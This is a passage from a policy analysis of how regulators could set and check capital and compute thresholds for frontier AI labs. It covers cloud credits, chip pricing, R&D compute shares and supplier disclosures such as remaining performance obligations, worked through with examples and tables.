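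Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic as a whole has minimum commitments of $121.3 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $44.9 billion for Microsoft's. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the cloud companies deliver it. A regulator that added this $276.2 billion to the $141 billion Anthropic had raised before its IPO would get about $417 billion. That total wouldn't be meaningful, because Anthropic will spend some of the $141 billion on meeting the commitments.

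Legislators could avoid double counting by setting separate thresholds for capital and compute, and covering a lab that crosses either. They could also use a single total and subtract any cash that the lab must spend on computing already in the count. Separate thresholds would be easier to apply, because a single total would require a regulator to compare the investment contract with the cloud contract.

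### One announcement and seven totals

Imagine a new lab announces $3 billion from a cloud company and several funds. It gets $600 million in cash at closing and will get another $1.4 billion if it meets a series of milestones. The remaining $1 billion is cloud credits, which the lab can use in equal parts over four years.

The cloud company calculated the $1 billion using its list price of $4 for an hour on one chip, so the credits buy 250 million hours. Large customers pay $2.40 an hour, which makes the same hours worth $600 million at market price. Supplying those hours costs the cloud company $1.40 each, or $350 million in total.

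| What the regulator counts | Total | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything announced | $3 billion | Yes |
| Cash received at closing | $600 million | No |
| Cash received, plus one year's credits at market price | $750 million | No |
| Cash received, plus one year's credits at list price | $850 million | No |
| Cash received, plus all the credits at the supplier's cost | $950 million | No |
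| Cash received, plus all the credits at market price | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Cash received, plus all the credits at list price | $1.6 billion | Yes |

If the lab meets every milestone, it will have received $2 billion in cash and every rule in the table will cover it, though some will apply sooner than others. If it misses every milestone, it will never have more than $600 million in cash plus the credits, and whether it ever counts as large will depend on which rule is chosen.

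The total also depends on how the computing is priced. List prices are easy to look up, but large customers rarely pay them, and a cloud company that wants its investment to look large has a reason to use them. The supplier's cost measures what the investor gave up, which a size test isn't meant to measure. Two labs with the same number of chip hours would have different totals if one supplier ran its data centres more cheaply, and the regulator would need the suppliers' private accounts to learn their costs.

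Market price is the closest to what the lab would otherwise have paid. It is harder to establish than a list price because large customers negotiate in private. A regulator could collect the negotiated prices from cloud companies and publish a quarterly average, which would give every lab the same figure to use.

The value of the credits can also change after the lab receives them. If the cloud company halved its list price to $2, unused credits would buy twice as many hours, although their face value would stay the same. If the market price fell to $1.60 and the list price stayed at $4, the 250 million hours would be worth $400 million instead of $600 million. The lab's total would drop from $1.2 billion to exactly $1 billion, which is no longer above the threshold.

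For a capital test, the simplest approach is to fix the value of the computing on the day the lab signs. The figure will become less accurate over four years, but the lab will know its status at once and won't move in and out of the upper tier as chip prices change.

### Which promises should count

Each rule for counting promises trades early warning against the risk of including money that never arrives.

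| Rule | When the money counts | What a regulator has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count announcements | On the day of the announcement | A press release | Includes plans that fall through |
| Count all binding promises | When the lab signs | The contract | Includes money the lab may never earn |
| Count promises that need only time to pass | When the lab signs, or when it meets the last real condition | The contract, and whether the lab has met the condition | Omits milestone payments that are very likely |
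| Count only what the lab has received | When each payment or delivery arrives | Bank and cloud records | Applies late |

Counting only receipts is fairest to a lab that might never get the rest of its money, and the figures are hard to dispute. But it loses much of the early warning that makes a capital test useful. In the example, a regulator would count only one year's credits after a year, even though the lab could have planned a four-year research programme around the promised credits from the start.

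The third rule keeps more of that warning. It would have counted all $30 billion of SoftBank's 2026 investment in February, seven months before the last payment was due. It would have counted $20 billion of the 2025 commitment immediately and the other $20 billion in October, when OpenAI restructured, about two months before SoftBank's final payment. It would never have counted Nvidia's $100 billion. Amazon's $35 billion would have counted when OpenAI met the milestone or when Amazon chose to pay, whichever came first. Anthropic's facility would count bit by bit as Amazon delivers the capacity that lets Anthropic draw on it.

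Under the third rule, the lab in the example counts as having raised $1.2 billion at signing, so it is covered. That total includes the credits, because the lab only has to wait for them, but not the $1.4 billion, which it still has to earn. If the cloud company could cancel the credits at any time, they would count only once the lab used them.

The law would have to ignore routine conditions. Amazon didn't have to buy the remaining shares if OpenAI was insolvent, had agreed to sell itself or lacked a necessary regulatory approval. Large investments usually have such conditions, and if these stopped a promise from counting, the third rule would omit almost everything until it was paid.

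A more serious objection is that some milestones are almost certain to be met. A lab might need only to hire 50 researchers to receive $1 billion, and it would be odd to ignore that money for months. A lab could also ask for such a milestone to stay below the threshold. The regulator could count the money when the lab met the condition rather than when the payment arrived, but the lab would still be below the threshold until it had hired the researchers. Officials could count the money sooner if they estimated the lab's chance of meeting the condition, but this would lead to constant arguments, and a lab couldn't tell from its contracts whether it was over the threshold.

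Announcements could still trigger a request for information. A lab that announced an investment of more than $1 billion might have 30 days to send the regulator a schedule of payments that lists their conditions and any computing included in the total. A company with a signed contract could do this quickly. The lab's tier would then depend on the terms of the contract, and the regulator would know from the start which milestones to watch.

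The third rule would be the hardest for outsiders to check. Amazon's public accounts include the cash it paid OpenAI but not the milestone. The regulator would have to see the unredacted contract and could then publish only the result, as it might do with other secret funding figures.

### Donated compute under the FRONTIER Act and SB 1047

A spending test has a similar problem. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives counts amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development but doesn't mention computing that a developer gets free.

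Spending on development counts regardless of where the cash came from. If an investor gives a lab $800 million that the lab must spend on the investor's cloud, the money counts when the lab pays or owes its bills for development work. If the lab gets computing at a discount, only the discounted price counts. A lab that uses free credits neither pays nor owes anything for them, so on a plain reading they add nothing to the total.

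Credits that a lab receives in exchange for shares are less clear. A court could reasonably treat the value of those shares as an amount paid, because the lab has given up something valuable and accountants generally record an expense when a company pays a supplier in shares. But then two labs could train identical models on identical chips, and only the one that had given its supplier shares would add anything to its total.

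The supplier pays to run the chips, but its costs would count towards the lab's total only if it were an affiliate, which requires control. A large investor can easily invest without gaining control. Rijo reports that Amazon has capped its stake in Anthropic at 12%.

The gap could decide which tier a lab belongs in. Suppose the lab in the example meets its milestones and, over 36 months, spends $850 million in cash on development and uses credits worth $450 million at market price for the same purpose. Counting the credits would raise its spending from $850 million to $1.3 billion, which is above the bill's $1 billion line. The lab would then be a large frontier developer if it also had more than $50 million in revenue over the same period. Congress could settle this by adding the market value of free or discounted computing to the definition.

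The objection that this would penalise charities and universities that train models on donated chips applies to very few of them, because they would also have to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and pass the $1 billion line. A charity or university that did both would have far more computing than most companies.

California's vetoed SB 1047 handled donated compute better because it valued training at average cloud prices, regardless of who paid. Suppose the lab uses 75 million hours of its credits on one training run, slightly more than the 69 million needed to reach 10^26 operations in the earlier example. At $2.40 an hour, the run would cost $180 million, well above the bill's $100 million threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same run on free credits would probably add nothing to the lab's spending.

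The method is imperfect because an average that included small customers would be closer to the list price than to what a lab would pay. At $4 an hour, the same run would cost $300 million.

Legislators could keep the pricing method and drop the per-model test. Each year a lab would multiply the chip hours it had used for development by the average price for large customers. If the result exceeded what the lab had paid for those hours, it would add the difference to its development spending. In the example, the lab uses 62.5 million hours of credits a year, so at $2.40 an hour it would add $150 million.

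## What do chip purchases and cloud contracts say about the models a lab can train?

A regulator can convert a sum of money into a rough number of training operations, which shows how large a model a lab could afford to train. That number is a much poorer guide to how large a model the lab will actually train, because labs use most of their computing for experiments and for serving customers.

### From dollars to operations

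Suppose a lab has $1 billion to spend on chips that rent for $2.50 an hour. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the lab achieves 40% of that speed. (Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.)

1. Divide the money by the hourly price. The lab can afford 400 million hours on one chip.
2. Multiply by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, which gives 1.44 × 10^12 seconds.
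3. Multiply by the chip's top speed, which gives 1.44 × 10^27 operations.
4. Multiply by 40%, which leaves about 5.8 × 10^26 operations.

At the same rates, reaching the legal line of 10^26 operations costs about $174 million.

Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual standard for comparison, rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably in part because of demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. If an H100 still rented for $2 at the start of the year, it now rents for around $2.60. Newer chips are faster, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts one of Nvidia's GB200 chips as 2.53 H100s. The GB200 price in the table is an assumption.

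| Chip and method | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% of top speed | $2.60 | $183 million | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| H100, 16-bit arithmetic, 25% of top speed | $2.60 | $292 million | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| H100, 8-bit arithmetic, 40% of top speed | $2.60 | $91 million | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| GB200, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% of top speed | $4.50 | $125 million | 8.0 × 10^26 |

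A faster chip makes training cheaper only if its price rises proportionally less than its speed. If an H100 costs $2.60 an hour, a GB200 makes training cheaper only if it costs less than about $6.58 an hour.

Numerical precision matters just as much. In 8-bit arithmetic, a chip stores each number less precisely and performs twice as many operations a second. The state laws count operations at any precision, so a lab that trains this way reaches their compute threshold for half the money. Training would cost $91 million, which would also have put the model below the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

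*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips cost between $1.50 and $3 an hour and run at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed during the main stage of training. With those figures, 10^26 operations on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic could cost anywhere from $120 million to $562 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because the model has to produce long answers before it can learn from them. At 10% of maximum speed and $2.60 an hour, the same number of operations would cost about $730 million.

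### Why a contract total overstates training

Cloud contracts often run for several years, so a lab can't use all the computing it has contracted for in a training run today. A $1 billion contract spread evenly over five years provides $200 million of computing a year. If the lab puts 30% of one year's computing into its largest training run, that run costs $60 million. At $2.50 an hour and the speeds in the first example, the run uses about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, roughly a third of the legal threshold. A regulator who assumed the whole contract went into one run would estimate almost six times the threshold.

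With the same 30% share, the lab would need a five-year contract worth about $2.9 billion to train one model above the line. But it could do so with the $1 billion contract by putting 87% of a year's computing into a single run. The contract therefore puts a rough upper limit on what the lab can train, and how close the lab comes to it depends on how it uses its computing.

Spreading a contract's total evenly over its years can also understate how much computing a lab will have soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion, which is mostly for computing, falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. An even split until the end of 2045 would give about $47 billion a year. The regulator therefore needs the delivery schedule as well as the total.

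The total depends on what it includes. The $276.2 billion that Sean reports covers only Anthropic's minimum commitments to three cloud companies. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a figure twice as large. The $900.9 billion covers purchases and leases of all kinds. All three figures come from versions of the same prospectus. A threshold for "compute commitments" would have to specify which obligations and years it covers.

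### How labs divide their compute

The 30% in the example is probably too high. Denain and Wu define a final training run as the one that produces a released model, including its later fine-tuning. They find that labs spend a small part of their research and development (R&D) computing budget on such runs. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that labs never release.

The table combines their results with estimates from Epoch AI, which published their work. The last column gives the total for all of a company's final training runs, so its largest run used less than the figure shown.

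| Company and period | R&D computing | Computing to serve customers | R&D share | Final runs as a share of R&D computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | No estimate |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

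For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs, the last column uses a full year of spending that begins in 2024.

The OpenAI estimate starts from documents the company showed investors in September 2024. Journalists reported that these listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure and added it to the training figure. The documents also relied on projections for the last three months of 2024.

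The cost of the final runs is less certain. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). The run would have cost $130 million if every input were at the bottom of its range, and $1.2 billion if every input were at the top. The actual cost is probably somewhere in the middle, but a regulator couldn't base a penalty on an estimate with such a wide range.

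MiniMax and Z.ai published audited spending when they listed their shares, so their R&D totals are more reliable, but their spending on final training runs is still an estimate. A video model accounts for much of MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%, with a range of 6% to 24%. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware it owns. Final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so they make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending, which is what these percentages measure.

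Final training runs took less than a quarter of R&D computing at all three companies, whose budgets differed by a factor of 35, but three companies are too few to establish a rule. At OpenAI, final runs took about 7% of all computing in 2024. If the lab with the $1 billion contract used the same share, its final runs would total about 8 × 10^24 operations in a year.

The share of a lab's computing that goes to customers changes as the lab grows. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between R&D and customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A lab with no product has hardly any customers, so nearly all its computing goes to R&D. Compute spending is therefore better evidence of the models a pre-revenue lab can train than of the models OpenAI can train.

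Even so, the hypothetical lab with $3 billion might not be a frontier developer. It spends $400 million a year on development. If all of that were spent on computing, the lab would have to put about 46% of it into one run to reach 10^26 operations. That is twice the highest share in the table.

Accounts may also not clearly separate the compute used for training from the compute used to serve customers. Running a finished model is called inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes labs that use more inference to give customers better answers from labs that use it inside a longer training process. The chips do much the same work in both cases, so a regulator would have to ask what the lab did with the model's answers.

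### Chips owned, rented and reserved

A lab can own chips, rent them by the hour or reserve capacity that a supplier will deliver later. These arrangements provide different evidence of what the lab can do now.

Buying chips costs more up front than renting them, but the lab can use them for longer. Suppose an installed chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server and network. A lab could buy 20,000 of them with $1 billion, and they would take about 146 days to perform 10^26 operations at the H100's speed. If they ran continuously, they would provide 175 million chip-hours a year. The same $1 billion would rent 385 million chip-hours in total at $2.60 each, so the purchased chips would have provided more after a little over two years, ignoring the cost of electricity. A spending test that counts purchases when the lab pays for them would treat a lab that spent $1 billion on buying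 chips the same as one that spent it on renting them.

A test based only on chip purchases would miss some of the largest developers. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). At that pace, it would fall just short of a purchase threshold of $1 billion a year. By the end of June, it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

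The company that owns a chip may not be the one that trains models on it. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Counting those chips toward xAI would credit it with computing it can't use to train models. Computing should instead count toward whoever controls its use.

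Reserved capacity is the earliest sign of what a lab can train but the least certain, because the supplier may deliver late and the lab may be able to cancel. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes when the company can cancel. Suppose a lab signs for $200 million of computing a year over five years but can leave after the first year for a fee of $50 million. Its binding commitment is $250 million, although the contract's headline value is $1 billion. A regulator could count the $250 million at signing and add each later year once the lab can no longer cancel it.

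Binding contracts also matter for safety because they can leave a lab with spare chips for training. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave while its cloud commitments remain. If demand fell, a lab in that position would still have to pay for chips its customers no longer used, and it could move them to training at little extra cost. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that computing reserved for customers will always go to them.

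### Does efficiency break the link between spending and capability?

If labs can train better models with less computing, a count of dollars or chips may be a poor guide to what those models can do. Anthropic provided evidence for this in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, presents data on its progress and reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish making the same point and adding that many models used far less.

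*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the number includes reinforcement learning. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside the state laws' definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if even one of its models meets that definition. But a lab that released only models like the smaller ones would never become a frontier developer, so its size would not matter under the state laws.

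Kaplan's word "most" allows exceptions. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov guesses from prices and published charts that the strongest Claude models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, which would be consistent with Kaplan's wording.

Anthropic had enough chips to train larger models than it did. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the company was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in two and a half days. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A training run of 10^26 operations, at $183 million, would have cost less than 2% of that. A company-wide spending test would easily detect these resources, which a per-model threshold misses.

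In 2025, OpenAI also spent more on learning how to train models and less on the final training run. The final run for GPT-5 used less computing than the one for GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on R&D computing would rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

There is also a theoretical reason to watch total R&D computing. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, so efficiency is partly something that labs buy. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that expresses this as:

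software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If a lab quadruples its R&D computing while its labour, including work by AI systems, stays the same, progress becomes about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents behind this figure are assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion doesn't depend on them. Kaplan likewise attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms but still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

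This defence works for the leading labs but not for those that follow them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on one scale and estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. That rate is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The table applies it to a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, and assumes that the final training run uses 10% of the lab's R&D computing.

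| When a lab reaches the same ability | Operations needed | Cost of the final run | R&D computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | $183 million | $1.8 billion |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10^25 | $30 million | $304 million |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10^24 | $5 million | $51 million |

A $1 billion spending threshold would cover only the first of the three labs. The real costs for followers may be even lower, since a lab that knows what worked can skip many experiments. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

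Lowering the training-compute threshold enough to cover followers would also cover many other developers. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes a proposed international agreement that would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor it above 10^22. At the same H100 prices, runs of those sizes would cost about $1.8 million and $18,000. Thresholds that low may suit a treaty to halt AI development, but they would be a poor test of which companies can afford an annual audit.

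Efficiency is therefore a reason to prefer a company-wide spending threshold to a per-model one, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, but only for finding the labs most likely to develop new abilities. Neither threshold will identify everyone who can reproduce an existing ability. A regulator has to examine the models to do that. Kaplan discusses one possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. But it doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a model's skill.

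### Which costs should count

A company-wide test still needs rules about what to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles designed for individual models, but most of them also suit a test of the whole company.

Casper and colleagues' main recommendation is to count everything a developer does to produce a model, including failed versions, synthetic data and any "teacher" model whose answers the developer trains on. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million, but Casper and colleagues point out that this figure left out the stronger model that helped train it. They also criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which would count only the end-to-end training run and leave out discarded attempts. Denain and Wu estimate that counting only final runs would have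 left out about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024.

Casper and colleagues would not count models and datasets that a developer downloads for free, because nobody can reliably trace their cost and they are available to everyone. They suggest an exception for anything the developer itself released in, say, the previous six months. Without it, a lab could publish a half-finished model, download it again and count only the remaining work.

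The principles differ from the July text of the FRONTIER Act in several ways.

| Cost | Casper and colleagues | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | Count | Count |
| Buying chips for development | Purchase doesn't count | Full price counts at once |
| Researchers' pay | Doesn't count | Probably counts |
| Work that only reduces risks to society | Exempt, if the developer can justify it | Security and evaluation count |

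Salaries show little about the size of a training run, so it makes sense to leave them out of a per-model test. Leaving them out makes less sense for a test meant to find the labs that will advance the field, because labour has a slightly larger exponent than computing in Greenblatt's equation. A company-wide test should probably include researchers' pay, which also appears in ordinary accounts.

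Casper and colleagues want the safety exemption so that a lab never has a reason to cut safety work to stay under a threshold. But this exemption is harder to judge, because much safety research also makes models more useful and labs would have a strong incentive to label other work as safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same difficulty in defining which computing to restrict. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, they prefer to restrict too much rather than too little. They would exempt narrow safety work but suggest dropping that exemption if it proves too hard to apply.

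Exempting safety work from a spending threshold would exclude only a small share of a lab's computing. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). An exemption of that size would reduce a lab's counted R&D computing from $1.05 billion to $987 million, so it would matter only to labs very close to a $1 billion threshold. Those labs can afford the heavier duties with or without their safety budgets, and counting all of their spending would spare the regulator a difficult argument.

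Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and computing, and crossing either one would trigger duties. A lab that pays experts to write its training data spends a lot but uses little computing, while a lab that generates the data with a model uses a lot of computing but spends little. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures don't exist, but they would have to list each estimate and exemption in a report that an auditor could check. A lab that owns its chips could value the chip hours it uses for development at market rental prices, much as SB 1047 would have done for training runs.

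## Who can check what compute a lab has bought?

A regulator could look for a private lab's compute purchases in the accounts of the companies that sell it computing. The lab publishes no accounts, but many of these sellers are listed on stock markets and have to report their sales.

Checking a lab's purchases against its suppliers' totals works for OpenAI, whose orders are large enough to change those totals. It mostly fails for labs with a few billion dollars, the ones a compute test is supposed to find. To check those labs, a regulator would need their contracts, which no US agency seems to collect routinely.

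### What suppliers have to publish

Listed American companies report their remaining performance obligations (RPO), the value of what they have signed contracts to supply but have not yet delivered. If a lab signs a five-year cloud contract for a fixed $1 billion, the supplier's RPO rises by $1 billion and then falls by $200 million a year as the supplier delivers the computing. The commitment therefore appears in the accounts well before most of the revenue does.

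Remaining performance obligations (RPO) leave out some payments whose size isn't fixed in advance, according to *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies*, a note to the cloud company Oracle's annual accounts. A lab that pays only for the hours it uses might therefore add little to the total. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, prefers a broader figure called revenue backlog. According to a company release on Business Wire, this is RPO plus other amounts that CoreWeave estimates it will earn under committed contracts.

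Neither figure identifies customers. Under US accounting rules, a company must disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer. It must also report a material contract outside its ordinary business on Form 8-K within four business days. Selling computing is ordinary business for a cloud company, so it usually has to report a customer's contract only if the company's business substantially depends on that contract.

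### One customer in a $664 billion total

The table shows how much a customer would have to spend in a year to reach the 10% threshold at each of three suppliers, if the supplier's revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level.

| Supplier | Contracts still to deliver | Yearly purchases needed to reach 10% of revenue | What the supplier has disclosed about its largest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
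| Oracle | $664 billion (August 2026) | $7.7 billion | No share for any named customer |
| Microsoft | $678 billion (June 2026) | $37 billion | OpenAI's share, about 45% at the end of 2025 |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion (September 2026) | $1.5 billion | No customer above 35% in September 2025 |

The totals come from Oracle (2026), Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* and Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. A lab with a five-year, $1 billion contract would be far below the 10% threshold at all three companies. At Microsoft, the whole contract would be about 0.15% of the total, which Microsoft rounds to the nearest billion.

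It is hard to tell from Oracle's accounts what a lab has bought, even when the contract is very large. In June 2025 Oracle filed an 8-K about several new cloud agreements, one of which it expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year. It didn't name the customer. News reports later attributed about $300 billion of Oracle's remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue not yet recognized) to OpenAI, but *Oracle, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, found no such figure in either company's filings or statements. Oracle also disclosed that no customer had accounted for 10% or more of its revenue in any of the last three financial years.

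The timing fits the news reports. Oracle's RPO rose from about $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion three months later. That $317 billion increase could include one $300 billion contract or several smaller ones. Later changes are even harder to interpret, because new orders raise RPO while deliveries lower it. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts between June and August 2026, yet its RPO rose by only $26 billion.

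Some contracts also understate how much computing the customer will have. Oracle said in its previous quarterly results that many of its recent large customers had either prepaid for chips or bought chips and supplied them to Oracle. It valued this hardware at $75 billion. A lab that supplies its own chips may pay Oracle only to house, power and run them. A regulator would then have to find the chip purchase separately and avoid counting prepaid chips twice.

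CoreWeave is easier to follow because it is smaller and announces more of its deals. In late 2025, Parameter's *CoreWeave CRWV stock drops as third quarter beat can't offset weak outlook* listed a six-year agreement with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion and a $6.5 billion expansion with OpenAI, but also a contract with an unnamed "hyperscaler", or very large cloud company. Each customer becomes harder to identify as CoreWeave adds more of them. Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports that the largest customer made up no more than 35% of the backlog, down from 85% at the start of that year.

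Quarterly accounts also arrive late. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) noted on 11 August that CoreWeave had reported a backlog of about $104 billion for the end of June 2026. That total excluded more than $25 billion that customers had committed since June, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*. CoreWeave first included those commitments in the total it published in November, so a contract signed in early July would have taken about four months to reach the accounts.

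A signed contract also doesn't show how much capacity is working. CoreWeave had contracted for more than 4.6 gigawatts of electrical power, of which just over 1.7 gigawatts was in use, according to Global Data Center Hub.

### OpenAI's $250 billion order

Readers of Microsoft's accounts can compare an announced deal with what followed, which is rarely possible. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

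Microsoft's commercial remaining performance obligation, the contracted revenue it has yet to recognize, rose from $392 billion at the end of September to $625 billion three months later. The $233 billion increase suggests that the order was real, but contracts with other customers and deliveries on earlier orders also affected the total.

On its next call with investors, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its RPO, or about $281 billion (StatementDog's transcript, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*). That is enough to cover the whole $250 billion order plus about $31 billion of older commitments. The announced order therefore seems to have become a binding contract at close to its full value, unlike Nvidia's $100 billion letter of intent to OpenAI.

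It is not certain that OpenAI will use and pay for the whole $281 billion order. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German news report, puts OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $10 billion for July to September 2026. At that rate, the order would take about seven years to complete. Some of the $10 billion may also be a share of OpenAI's revenue rather than payment for computing, so OpenAI may be working through the order more slowly than that.

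Outsiders could make this comparison only because Microsoft chose to publish the 45%. On the previous call, its finance chief answered a question about customer concentration without naming any customer, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. Investors were worried about Microsoft's dependence on one customer, so Microsoft had a reason to reassure them that the other 55% was growing. Investors won't ask about a lab that makes up 0.15% of Microsoft's orders.

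OpenAI is also unusually visible because Microsoft owns part of it. Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026* (2026) puts the stake at about 27%. According to capefearadvisors, accounting rules can require a company to name a business it has invested in while letting it report its customers as a single total. Less is disclosed about a lab that rents from a cloud company with no stake in it.

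### What two smaller labs have disclosed

SSI and Thinking Machines Lab are closer to the kind of lab a revenue test misses. Their public announcements leave out most of the information a regulator would need. A dash in the table means no figure seems to be public.

| Deal | Price of the computing | Chips | Power | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI and Google Cloud, April 2025 | – | Google's own AI chips, number not given | – | – |
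| SSI and Nvidia, 2026 | – | Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, number not given | – | – |
| Thinking Machines Lab and Nvidia, March 2026 | – | Vera Rubin systems, number not given | At least one gigawatt | Several years, with the first systems due in early 2027 |

Google's announcement showed little more than that SSI had a supplier. The Nvidia deal is expected to increase SSI's capacity tenfold, but outsiders can't calculate the new total from that because SSI hasn't published its existing capacity.

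The gigawatt looks more useful, and CoreWeave's results give a rough idea of its price. CoreWeave earned $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 with about 1.7 gigawatts running, or roughly $8.6 billion per gigawatt a year. At that price, one year of the announced capacity would cost Thinking Machines Lab more than the $7 billion it would have raised in total if its planned $5 billion round closed. The capacity may arrive gradually, Nvidia or a lender may help to pay for it, or the gigawatt may be an ambition that depends on later funding. The announcement doesn't make clear which is true, so a regulator couldn't treat it as a binding commitment.

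Even so, the announcements would clearly be enough for a regulator to write to both labs and ask for their contracts. But a lab that wanted to avoid such a request could just not announce its deal.

### Buildings, power lines and satellite images

A large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the biggest AI sites by combining satellite images, local permits and companies' own statements. Images taken months apart show when the roof goes on and the cooling equipment arrives. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so analysts can count the cooling units, look up how much heat each can remove, and work out roughly how much power the building can use. Permits for backup generators and applications for power connections provide a second estimate.

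Physical evidence can also reveal what a company hasn't reported. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, published aerial photographs of about 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, where the company had applied for a permit for only 15.

Permits often come more than a year before the chips start running, but the name on them may not be the lab's. Meta, for example, developed its large Louisiana site through a company called Laidley LLC. Local officials and the electricity company have to know how much power a building needs and whether its generators pollute the air, but they have no reason to ask who will train models inside.

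When a lab rents its computing, it may be easy to find out who owns the building without learning which lab is using it. A satellite image of xAI's Colossus 1 would have looked the same before and after Anthropic rented it.

Smaller labs are harder to find because they need only part of a site. At the H100 speed and efficiency in the earlier calculations, about 29,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a lab using them would need about 40 megawatts. That is 2.4% of the power CoreWeave already uses, and the lab's chips could share a hall with those of several other customers.

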